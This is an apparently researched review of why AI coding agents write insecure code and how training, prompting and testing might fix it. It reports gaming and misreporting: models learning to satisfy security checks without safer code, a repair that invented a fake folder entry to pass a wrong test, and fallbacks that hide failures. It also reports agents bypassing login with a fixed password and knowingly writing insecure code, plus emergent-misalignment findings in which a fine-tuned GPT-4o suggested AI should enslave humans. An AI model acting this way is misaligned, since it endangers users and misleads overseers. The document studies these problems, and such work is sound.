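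Counting only the changes that carry some trace of AI use is safer, but it misses AI-written changes that carry none. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of pull requests in a sample of open-source AI projects had such a trace by mid-2026, and treats the figure as a minimum. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analysed 302,600 changes attributed to AI in 6,299 public repositories and found a sharp rise from the middle of 2025. A good deal of AI-written code is therefore already public, but these figures don't show how much of it developers keep when they assemble a training corpus.

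Researchers have also tested what happens when a model trains on its own code. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, put four small models through five rounds of this. In each round, the model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection. Some filters were external checks, such as whether the program compiled, and others used the model's own assessment of its work. The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and shows the most successful filter of each kind:

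| Model | Before | After, no filter | After, external check | After, own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse with every filter, including the external checks, and filtering by the model's own assessment gave the best final score for three of the four models. These results do not establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable training of this kind needs external checks. Developers who train models on generated code usually run tests to see whether a program gives the right answers, but none of these checks did.

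The experiment is also much harsher than anything likely to happen to a public corpus, because the models received no new human code. Old human-written code stays on GitHub when AI-written code arrives. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how AI-written language feeds back into society, cites a finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid this kind of collapse when generated data is added to real data instead of replacing it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which describes another retraining experiment on Python code, warns that the process could introduce subtle bugs or vulnerabilities. The warning about vulnerabilities remains a conjecture, and Song and colleagues measured only whether programs worked.

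Models can increasingly favour a bad practice without collapsing. In the invented corpus where 70 per cent of order-search queries are unsafe, a model at temperature 0.5 writes the unsafe version about 84 per cent of the time. If its code makes up 30 per cent of the next corpus, the share of unsafe queries rises to 74 per cent.

The same calculation shows that good habits can spread too. If only 30 per cent of the original queries had been unsafe, the share would have fallen to 26 per cent. Agents use placeholders consistently in some tests, so their code may well make SQL injection rarer in future training data. But they tend to leave out protections that nobody requested, and those omissions could become more common in the same way.

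## Can the habit be filtered, trained or prompted away?

Developers can remove many inherited vulnerabilities, but no remedy removes them all. On short tasks, the more successful methods raised the share of generated code that was both functional and secure by 2 to 36 percentage points, depending on the method and the model. These methods work best on faults with a recognisable form, such as SQL injection, and do little about missing access rules or poor design. Some also break working code.

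### Cleaning the corpus

Before training, developers can delete faulty code, select good code or have a model rewrite the existing code. Deletion takes little compute, and it cut security issues by about 45 per cent in the experiment by Improta and colleagues. Rewriting takes more compute because a model has to process every file, and some of the rewrites that Xue and colleagues tested changed what the code did.

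Filtering training data for quality requires a definition of good code. Microsoft's phi-1, a small model from 2023, popularized selecting code for its educational value. GPT-4 rated a sample of public files by how much a student could learn from them, and a classifier trained on those ratings filtered the rest. GPT-3.5 then wrote additional "textbooks" and exercises. With only 1.3 billion parameters, phi-1 solved about half of the HumanEval problems. But educational code can still be insecure. For example, a clear database tutorial may well paste user input into its queries to keep the code short.

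He and colleagues treat data curation as one layer of quality assurance, to use alongside controls on the model and its output. The other layers matter because deleting every unsafe query from the training data does not teach a model to limit login attempts.

Some people object that a model that never sees bad code may be worse at recognising it, and so worse at reviewing code or warning users about an old vulnerability. The cleaning experiments do not settle this, because they measured what the models wrote, not what they could recognise. An alternative is to keep the faulty code and label it as faulty, so the model learns from the contrast with good code.

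### Training on pairs of safe and unsafe code

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which uses pairs of programs that do the same job, one secure and one vulnerable. One pair creates a key for RSA, an encryption method whose keys should be at least 2,048 bits long. The two programs differ only in key length, which is 2,048 bits in the secure one and 1,024 in the vulnerable one.

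A program compares the two versions and marks the tokens that differ. The mask m is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

```
L_sec = - Σ m × ln P(token of the secure program)
L_vul = - Σ m × ln(1 - P(token of the vulnerable program))
```

Each probability depends on the request and the code so far. L_sec falls as the secure tokens become more likely, and L_vul falls as the vulnerable ones become less likely. Only about 9 per cent of the tokens in a typical pair differ, so without the mask L_vul would also penalise the good lines in the vulnerable program.

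Suppose the model has written everything up to the key size and gives 1,024 a probability of 0.7 and 2,048 a probability of 0.3. If each number is a single token, L_sec is -ln(0.3) = 1.20 and L_vul is -ln(1 - 0.7) = 1.20, for a total of 2.41. If training changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the total falls to 0.21. Unlike the pretraining loss, which is lowest when the model matches the corpus, this loss keeps falling until the probability of the secure version reaches 1.

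Finding the pairs is the hard part. The researchers used keywords and size limits to pick out 150,000 possible security fixes from 145 million changes to public GitHub projects. They then ran CodeQL on the project before and after each change. It could analyse about 25,000 of the projects, and in 1,211 cases it found a vulnerability before the change and none afterwards. Balancing and cleaning left 465 pairs, and adding an existing collection brought the total to 1,268. During training, the researchers mixed these with a much larger set of ordinary instructions so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

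They tested six small models on 60 coding scenarios:

| Model | Secure code, ordinary training | Secure code, with SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary training | HumanEval, with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder 3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
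| Llama 2 7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

The paper calls this "security-for-free", which is nearly right. HumanEval scores fell in all six models, but by less than three points, and scores on a second programming benchmark were mixed.

The security figures are probably too favorable. The researchers used CodeQL both to select many of the training pairs and to grade the output, a weakness shared with the cleaning experiments. They also measured security and function on different tasks, so a program could count as secure without working correctly. In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same programs, using six other open models, and found that SafeCoder raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure by 3 to 15 points.

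### Subtracting a bad habit

Wang, Das and colleagues also propose a cheaper method that works directly on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They train one copy of a model to prefer secure programs and another to prefer vulnerable ones. The difference between a trained copy and the original is a task vector, which records how every weight changed. They then combine the vectors:

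```
new = original + (secure copy - original) - 1.5 × (vulnerable copy - original)
```

If a weight is 2.0 in the original model, 2.3 in the secure copy and 1.8 in the vulnerable one, adding the secure copy's change and subtracting 1.5 times the vulnerable copy's change gives 2.0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.6. The weight moves towards the secure copy and away from the vulnerable one. But if both copies had moved to 2.2, the new value would be 2.0 + 0.2 - 0.3 = 1.9. The method would then undo a change that both copies learned and that might be useful for programming in general.

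The vectors therefore need to point in different directions, which ordinary fine-tuning does not achieve. When the researchers trained one copy on the secure programs and the other on the vulnerable ones, the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 for identical directions, -1 for opposite ones) ranged from 0.33 to 0.77. Both copies had apparently learned mostly how to write that sort of program. A training method that concentrates on the tokens that differ between the secure and vulnerable programs, much as SafeCoder does, lowered the similarity to between 0.03 and -0.73.

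With those vectors, the functional-and-secure rate was 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points higher than in the original models. Training took 0.7 to 1.8 hours of GPU time, compared with 7 to 17 for SafeCoder, and the finished model ran at practically the same speed as before. The method beat SafeCoder on five of the six models but did worse on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, where it reached 68.2 per cent against SafeCoder's 79.3.

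The main comparison covers just 17 tasks, and the researchers chose the factor of 1.5 after seeing results on those same tasks, which probably helped their method a little. A fairer test used 12 separate tasks with types of weakness missing from the training pairs, and all six models improved on those too, by 2 to 39 points. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the strongest current models would gain.

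In the same experiment, leaving out the vulnerable copy lowered the functional-and-secure rate by an average of 11.1 points, while leaving out the secure copy lowered it by 8.0. So bad code can be at least as useful as good code for teaching a model to write securely, if the training method treats it as something to avoid. This supports keeping some labelled vulnerabilities for later training when the corpus is cleaned, but not leaving unlabelled ones in the corpus, where pretraining teaches the model to predict them.

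### Rewarding secure code

Developers can also add a security check to the reward in reinforcement learning. The check can be a static analyser, a model trained to predict vulnerabilities, or a test that attacks the running program. As the earlier calculation showed, this can work well for the weaknesses that the check detects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, lists several papers from the same year on training with security rewards, including one on partial credit and another on rewarding individual tokens.

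A model may learn to satisfy a security check without writing more secure code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) found that progress measured by security signals can diverge from how often the code is both functional and secure on tests kept out of training. This happened both in reinforcement learning and when a model repeatedly repaired its code in response to a checker. The paper's method, FALCON, gives feedback based on counterexamples, which are concrete cases where the code fails. Used as a reward, this feedback improved results on the held-out tests, both alone and combined with an analyser or a learned reward. It requires a person or program to find an input that exposes the vulnerability.

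### Asking for secure code

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for secure code. In tests by Wu and colleagues, adding one sentence about security to the prompt helped some agents a great deal and one agent hardly at all. *Broken by Default* reports a gain of about 4 points from a security prompt.

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* compared three kinds of prompt with fine-tuning. The researchers gave five models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, ten unfinished web programs in each of four languages. They scanned 9,600 completions, mainly with CodeQL. The table gives the range of each model's average improvement:

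| Method | Fall in total severity of weaknesses | Fall in number of flawed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model insecure code and tell it not to write that | 9–34% | 4–23% |
| List general security practices | 40–50% | 28–43% |
| Have the model write its own security instructions first | 53–69% | 40–54% |
| Fine-tune on secure examples (four models) | 76–83% | 63–68% |

Although insecure examples were very useful in training, they helped least in the prompt. This fits the evidence that models imitate the code they are shown, even when it comes with a warning.

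Fine-tuning performed best, but its 54 training examples for each language were secure completions of the same ten programs used in the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from memorization, and the study cannot show how well it would carry over to new tasks.

More specific instructions did not reliably work better. In a smaller trial, the researchers told three models which secure functions to use. In Python this reduced total severity by 70 to 73 per cent, but in Java the change ranged from a 37 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase.

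### Supplying the missing knowledge

A general request for security leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. Retrieval methods look up relevant advice and add it to the request. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) organises real vulnerabilities and their fixes by the relationships between CWE entries. One agent predicts which weaknesses a task might lead to, and another checks whether the retrieved material is relevant. With Gemma 4 31B, this raised the functional-and-secure rate from 64.7 to 77.5 per cent. An ordinary search of the same kind of material reached 73.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from having any retrieved advice.

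Advice can also make a model too cautious. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a function must store user-supplied values for a web response header. An attacker can add header lines by putting a line break in a value. Without advice, Qwen3-Coder-30B omitted the check for line breaks in all five attempts. With advice from ordinary retrieval, its code blocked the attack, but in four of five attempts it also rejected legitimate values, such as a list of the user's preferred languages.

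Some retrieval methods do more harm than good. When Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one called SecGuide on 119 short tasks in *MACGEN*, GPT-4o's share of working programs fell from 81 to 34 per cent. Their own system divides the work among a planner, a security adviser, a programmer and a reviewer, and the adviser checks its guidance against what the program has to do. Across six models, this system raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by an average of 19.6 percentage points on the short tasks.

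The gain was smaller on larger tasks. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each improved by 20.2 points on the short tasks, but by 10 and 11 points respectively on BaxBench, where models write the server side of web applications. Both models are old and the benchmarks differ in more than size, but the result suggests that gains on single functions may not carry over to whole applications.

A static analyser can supply more specific guidance, because each warning points to a line of code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code* cites an earlier study in which GitHub Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5 per cent of the weaknesses when given CodeQL's warnings. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that runs the analyser after every line the model writes. If the analyser flags a line, the system deletes it and shows the model the warning before the model continues. This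 should stop an unsafe line from influencing later ones, but it can't help with faults the analyser doesn't recognise.

### Letting the model test its own work

The study by Al Mamun and Uddin combines retrieval with self-testing, and it is the best recent test of what these methods add to a strong agent. Their system, SecGent, works in four steps:

1. A model imagines an insecure solution to the task and uses the description to search a catalogue of 944 CWE entries. It picks the five most relevant.
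2. Before any code exists, a testing agent writes one functional test and one security test, based on the task and those entries.
3. A coding agent writes the program from the task and the same entries, without seeing the tests.
4. If the program fails a test, the coding agent sees the error and has up to two attempts at a repair. The system keeps a repair only if it passes a test that failed before and still passes any that succeeded.

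Imagining an insecure solution helps because a programming task rarely mentions what could go wrong. Searching the original CWE entries with the task description alone put the right weakness in the top five results 47 per cent of the time. Using an imagined solution, simpler descriptions of the entries and a re-ranking step together raised this to 89 per cent.

The researchers compared SecGent with Claude Code on 48 short tasks. Both used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and attempted every task five times, and the benchmark's own tests, which neither system saw, decided the results:

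| System | Working | Secure | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, told to check that the code works | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Claude Code, told to make it work and be secure | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Asking Claude Code for secure code made its programs more secure but broke some of them. Of the 240 attempts, about 13 fewer worked, and only about three more both worked and were secure. When Claude Code was told only to check that its code worked, its code for six of the 48 tasks was insecure in all five attempts. These failures look like defaults rather than occasional slips, so trying again would not have helped.

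SecGent's advantage came mostly from the retrieved knowledge, although the paper's title emphasises self-evaluation. On all 119 tasks, Sonnet 5.5 alone produced code that was both functional and secure 81.2 per cent of the time. With SecGent, the rate was 89.4 per cent before any repairs and 92.1 per cent after them. Across all five models in the study, repairs made 71 programs both functional and secure, but 66 of these had not worked beforehand, so the self-tests mainly caught broken code.

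A wrong test can also damage a correct program. One task asked for a listing of a folder's contents, and the testing agent wrongly expected the list to include the folder's own name. The original program was correct and secure, but the repair added a made-up entry with that name to pass the test, and the system kept the repair. In all, 11 of the 291 repairs that SecGent kept broke a program that had been both functional and secure.

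The method also takes more computing. For one program, SecGent can need four model calls for retrieval, two to write the tests and three to write and repair the code, while direct prompting needs one. The extra calls are worthwhile for code that handles payments. The narrow range of tasks is a bigger concern. Every task was a single function with a known type of weakness, and Al Mamun and Uddin say their results may not extend to whole projects.

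### When a fix adds a new weakness

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code* found new weaknesses much more often. Each kind of prompt introduced at least one type of weakness absent from the original completions in roughly a fifth of cases, and fine-tuning did so in about a tenth. Some of this may be chance, since ten new completions would differ from the first ten even with the same prompt. Most of the new weaknesses were less severe than the ones they replaced.

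The study suggests that some of these flaws arise because adding code for security creates more places for mistakes. When a prompt told models to check user input, they often wrote a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. Some of these patterns were so inefficient that an attacker could freeze the program by sending the right input. In other cases, a model added a log that was open to log injection.

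The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Al Mamun and Uddin counted a program as worse only if it failed the benchmark's tests, which target particular weaknesses. The other study counted any weakness the scan found. A system can therefore do very well on the first measure while adding faults that only the second would detect.

Functionality declined in both studies. When GPT-5 received the list of security practices, its Python code passed 83 per cent of functional tests, down from 96 per cent. Developers who use any of these methods need to rerun the functional tests as well as the security scan.

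### What the methods do not reach

In the comparison of prompts and fine-tuning, all four methods eliminated SQL injection in every model except GPT-5, where the results varied. Placeholders are a standard fix for SQL injection that works in almost any program. Poor input validation and missing request limits were much harder to eliminate, and even the best prompt failed to halve them. The right validation rules and request limits depend on the application.

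Access rules are harder still. For the order search, a retrieval system could find the CWE entry on missing authorisation and prompt the agent to check who is logged in. But the entry cannot contain the shop's own rule on whether support staff may search a customer's orders. Someone has to supply that, and Tenzai's tests suggest that an agent may still get a complicated rule wrong.

The experiments also provide little evidence on such faults. The ten programs in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code* included one designed to invite missing authentication and another designed to expose private information. Before any remedy, the scan found missing authentication in only one combination of model and language, and it never found exposed private information. Either the models handled these cases well or the scan missed the problems. The second explanation is at least plausible, given how badly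 agents did on information exposure in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The experiments cannot show whether a remedy reduces faults that the scan does not detect.

The methods covered here barely address poor design. Cleaning the training data reduced code smells within single functions, but none of the security methods rewards a model for reusing an existing function or dividing a large program sensibly. Developers could add such a reward if they had a reliable measure of good design, but good design is much harder to test for automatically than SQL injection.

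AI companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell which of these remedies they already use. The published accounts of ROME, Mellum 2 and MiniMax-M2 describe filters for duplicates or popularity and rewards for passing tests, none of which measures security directly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest in Veracode's October tests, but outsiders cannot tell from those scores whether the cause was cleaner data, security rewards or greater general ability.

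## How far can an agent's unrequested decisions be trusted?

Agents make many unrequested decisions well, but they often leave out protections that nobody asked for. In a 2026 audit of 200 public applications written almost entirely by AI, 91 per cent had at least one vulnerability. More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a security rule that the user had not stated. Models may have learned some of these omissions from public code. Others arose because an agent lost track of an unfinished task or did not know how people would use the application.

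### The decisions inside a login request

Unlike a tool that completes a few lines at a time, an agent may make dozens of choices before anyone checks its work, and its later choices build on the earlier ones. If a feature involves 20 independent choices and the agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will get all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time. The user may not know that some of these choices existed, and so would not think to check them. The argument from silent decisions is that the less a person specifies, the more the result depends on the model's defaults, and the less likely that person is to notice a bad one.

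Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, tested this with a web application that two agents each built six times. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex used GPT-5.4, both since superseded. The first prompt requested registration and login with an email address and password. It specified the database and required that users see only their own records. It also required a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of text that the browser sends with later requests to prove who is logged in.

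Many people would give less detail than this, yet the request still left these decisions open:

| Decision | What the agents did in 12 sessions |
|---|---|
| How to scramble stored passwords | Claude Code always used bcrypt, and Codex used PBKDF2 or scrypt; all three are sound |
| Whether to use a library for the tokens | Claude Code always did; Codex wrote its own token code in two sessions |
| Which passwords are too weak | Nine sessions accepted the password "a" |
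| Whether strangers can find out who has an account | All 12 sessions prevented this |
| How many wrong passwords to allow | No session set a limit |

The request also did not mention how to reset a lost password, whether to confirm email addresses, or what to do if the database is down.

The agents got some of these decisions right every time, so the argument about silent decisions does not show that defaults are generally bad. But their consistency also means that errors such as the missing limit on login attempts were defaults, whereas the calculation above assumed that errors were independent. Five static analysers found nothing wrong in any session.

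One silent decision can also determine many others. In the half of the sessions that used FastAPI, a Python web framework, the agents passed 92 to 96 per cent of the tests of stated requirements. With Next.js, a JavaScript framework, they averaged 73 to 75 per cent. Ong and Vikati trace about half of the gap to protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. In two of three Next.js sessions, Claude Code accepted uploads of executable programs, although the request allowed only two types of data file. Each combination of agent and framework had only three sessions, so the exact scores mean little, but letting an agent choose the framework may affect an application's security without the user knowing.

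### How often the choices go wrong

Agents also make choices in the commands they run, and these may never appear in the finished code. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) tested an agent called OpenHands on 93 setup tasks, such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database. It repeated the tasks with five models, from GPT-4o to Claude 4 Sonnet, all now old. An automatic detector flagged only 228 of the 12,462 actions (1.8 per cent) as insecure, but these occurred in 94 of the 455 runs (21 per cent).

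More than half of each model's insecure actions exposed sensitive information, for example by putting a password in a script. Others let every user of the machine change a file, or downloaded a script from the internet and ran it without checking it. The makers of popular tools often recommend running downloaded scripts this way in their installation instructions, so models had many chances to learn it.

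Claude 4 Sonnet acted insecurely in 27 per cent of its runs, the highest share, and GPT-4o in 16 per cent, the lowest. But Claude took more than twice as many actions as GPT-4o and completed more tasks, and about 1.9 per cent of each model's actions were insecure. The difference therefore mostly reflects how many actions each model took.

The detector was a prompt for GPT-4o. On 500 human-labelled actions, it raised no false alarms but found only 11 of the 18 insecure ones. Kozak and colleagues had tuned the prompt on those same actions, so it may do worse on new ones. Some of the flagged actions may also have been harmless, since a password in a script matters little inside a temporary test environment.

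Agents' contributions to real projects show a different mix of problems. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) used two language models to look for security smells, or patterns that suggest a risk, in 4,022 agent-written pull requests, and found at least one in 38.9 per cent of them. They examined only sensitive files, such as build settings and shell scripts, so this is not the rate for all agent-written code.

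Of these smells, 82.3 per cent concerned the supply chain, the outside software that a project relies on. Usually the project didn't specify a tool's exact version, so an attacker who took over the tool could slip new code into the project. Human programmers often do this too, and agents could well have inherited the habit. The most dangerous smells were passwords and keys written into files. Sakib and colleagues identified 74 genuine ones, and people had introduced 50 of them. Reviewers and automated tools flagged only 14.

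The security company DryRun watched three agents build complete applications, one pull request at a time. According to Help Net Security, the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each built a web application for tracking children's allergies and an online racing game. DryRun's own scanner found vulnerabilities in 26 of the 30 pull requests and counted 143 issues. Its scans of the six finished applications found 53, so the 143 must include issues that the agents later fixed or that more than one scan reported.

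*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides the best evidence on applications already in use. "Vibe coding" means describing an application in ordinary language and leaving an agent to build it. The researchers searched GitHub for projects where AI had started the project, written at least 90 per cent of the lines and made at least 90 per cent of the changes. They found 984 such web applications with working public sites and picked 200 at random.

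Two AI agents, each with two sets of auditing instructions, produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities. After removing duplicates and checking whether an attacker could exploit the rest, two researchers confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 applications. They rated nearly two thirds of these high or critical in severity. A healthcare provider's site, for instance, exposed a large amount of customer information.

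Injection flaws, which include SQL injection and cross-site scripting, affected 54 per cent of the public applications. The security company Tenzai found no exploitable case of either type in the 15 applications it commissioned. Tenzai used a few fixed specifications, while the public applications came from many users with different requests and tools. Some agents may have a strong default of using placeholders, but users cannot assume that every application built by an agent is free of injection flaws.

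None of these four studies shows that people would have done better. Deng and colleagues list industry figures for ordinary applications beside their own but warn against comparing the two directly, because they come from different methods.

### Habits, forgotten tasks and missing context

Deng and colleagues also examined the code and history behind each vulnerability and sorted the causes into three classes:

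| Class of defect | Share | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.4% | The agent or user did not recognise a security requirement | A page displayed outside text without neutralising scripts |
| Objective | 23.1% | The agent put getting the application to work ahead of security | To get around a login error, the agent added a second login with a fixed password |
| Memory | 13.5% | The agent did not finish a task or apply a protection everywhere | A login route never checked the password, and a "TODO" comment marked the missing step |

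These classes describe how a vulnerability entered the application, not where the model learned the behaviour. Inheritance is most plausible when the faulty code resembles ordinary public code, as with the page that did not neutralise scripts. It may also explain some of the objective defects. In one application, the agent "encrypted" login credentials with Base64, which anyone can reverse, and described this as suitable for a demo. Tutorials and sample projects contain many such shortcuts. Better training examples or security rewards could make these habits rarer.

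A forgotten task needs a different remedy. The agent's "TODO" comment showed that it had already identified the need for a password check, so more examples of secure logins would not have added anything new. A release check that blocks code with unfinished security tasks would have caught the omission.

A missing limit on login attempts can have different causes. In the tests by Ong and Vikati, neither agent added one. In DryRun's test, Help Net Security reports, every application contained code to limit requests, but none of the agents connected it. A reminder to think about repeated login attempts might have helped Ong and Vikati's agents. DryRun's agents needed a test that sent many requests to the finished application and checked that it began to refuse them.

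Agents can also make bad decisions because they lack context. One agent saved database backups as files inside a project and assumed that the user would keep them out of the public repository. The user published them, exposing people's email addresses and scrambled passwords. The agent could not have learned what this user knew from cleaner training code, but it could have asked, or set up the project to exclude the backups automatically.

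Most of the vulnerabilities (55.5 per cent) broke security rules that the request didn't state. Some of these may reflect poor coding habits and others missing context, because an unstated rule may apply to nearly every application or only to one. The study therefore can't show what share of the vulnerabilities models inherited from public code.

The researchers did test which remedies worked. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight conditions. The table gives the share of attempts in which the vulnerability returned under five of them:

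| Condition | Memory | Objective | Knowledge | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.6% | 37.7% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| Same, asking for code "ready for production" | 7.8% | 17.4% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| Same, with a security guide for the agent | 13.7% | 17.4% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| Same, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.5% | 29.0% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Detailed technical request, GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.2% | 55.1% | 42.2% | 45.7% |

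Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, even though the request named no vulnerability. The model could evidently avoid many of these mistakes but did not do so by default. The security guide worked nearly as well overall, but unfinished tasks came back in 6 of 21 attempts with or without it. That result is tentative because only seven of the 70 vulnerabilities were of this kind.

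Detailed technical instructions made security considerably worse. The researchers concluded from the agents' records that the agents followed such requests more literally and used less security judgement of their own. A longer request therefore doesn't necessarily leave fewer dangerous decisions to the agent, because it can specify many technical details without covering security and discourage the agent from adding protections itself.

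In about a fifth of the attempts that reintroduced a vulnerability, the agent acknowledged the danger and wrote the insecure code anyway. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared agents' secure and insecure working solutions and found that agents had planned and tested for unstated security requirements more often in the secure ones. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may have encouraged both this behaviour and secure code. But it suggests that training could target how agents look for unstated requirements as well as the final code.

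### Fallback code

Agents also decide, without telling the user, what a program does when something fails. A fallback is a second method that a program uses if the first one fails. Some fallbacks are sensible, such as showing yesterday's weather forecast with its date when today's is unavailable. Others hide the failure, so the user doesn't know that part of the program isn't working.

In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking Codex for an algorithm to group a wiki's pages by topic. Goedecke writes that agents given this kind of task usually add a simpler method in case the algorithm fails, such as sorting pages alphabetically. Someone testing the idea might then judge the algorithm by results it did not produce. Goedecke has seen the same habit in Claude Code and Copilot, including cases where an agent made up placeholder data to use when a request to another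 service failed.

The habit becomes a security problem when the fallback replaces a protection. All three agents in DryRun's test wrote fallback secrets into the racing game. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```python
secret = os.environ.get("JWT_SECRET", "dev-secret")
```

The program looks for the secret it uses to sign login tokens in its settings. If the secret is missing, it uses "dev-secret" instead. The application starts and users can log in, so every functional test passes, but anyone who has seen the code can forge a token for any account. The safer version has no second value:

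```python
secret = os.environ["JWT_SECRET"]
```

If the setting is missing, this program stops with an error, and somebody has to fix it before the application can run.

One application in the audit by Deng and colleagues had a similar fault. The agent called an encryption function that does not exist. The call failed, but the error handling around it let the program keep storing secrets without effective encryption. Calling a nonexistent function would normally have crashed the program and exposed the mistake.

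Models could have picked up this habit from public code, where tutorials often include default secrets so that readers can run the example straight away. Goedecke guesses that reinforcement learning is responsible, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed. The reward formula from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose a model adds a fallback in 20 per cent of its attempts, fallbacks raise the average reward by 0.03, and β is 0.01. Training then multiplies the odds of a fallback by e³, or about 20, and the share of attempts with a fallback rises to 83 per cent.

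Both explanations could be true, since pretraining could supply the pattern and the reward could make it more common, but the remedies differ. If the reward is the main cause, cleaning the corpus will not do much while training still favours programs that keep running whatever goes wrong. Developers could instead add tests that make a component fail on purpose and require the program to report it. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show how much the reward contributes. For now, the reward explanation rests on a plausible mechanism and programmers' impressions.

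### Insecure code and a model's wider conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues asked whether writing insecure code makes a model's other behaviour suspect. *Nature* published a later version of their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained an undisclosed vulnerability. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, and suggested that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to those questions. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

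The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions those researchers had registered in advance. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the questions.

The most informative part of the experiment is a control in which users requested insecure code for teaching. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the answers contained the same kinds of vulnerability, but the model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did a model trained on secure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the teaching context removed most of the effect, but not all of it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way still wrote insecure code about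 as often as models trained on insecure code without the teaching context, and that they gave a few misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class.

The result seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the assistant, since the vulnerabilities alone do not explain it. In the main experiment's examples, the assistant gives people harmful code while appearing to help them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after the harmful training, including one associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

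Ordinary poor code in pretraining does not seem to have the same effect. GPT-4o had presumably already learned from a great deal of public code, yet it gave no misaligned answers before the fine-tuning. Safety training might have hidden an earlier effect, but Wang and colleagues also tested a version without that training. It gave some harmful answers in a few narrow areas but showed no general misalignment.

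The training data also differed greatly from public code, since every example in the harmful set contained a vulnerability, whereas Improta and colleagues found security problems in about 1 per cent of public Python functions. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, the degree of misalignment depended on the fraction that was incorrect. A file on GitHub is also not usually an answer to someone who has asked for help, and its author probably did not know that it was insecure. In this respect, it resembles the teaching examples more than the deceptive ones, although it lacks the explanation that the teaching examples included.

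*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that training on requests for advice caused much more misalignment than training on function completions, even when the underlying content was the same. Much of the code in a pretraining corpus is closer to function completion. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on natural, human-written data and saw broad misalignment only when the resulting model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

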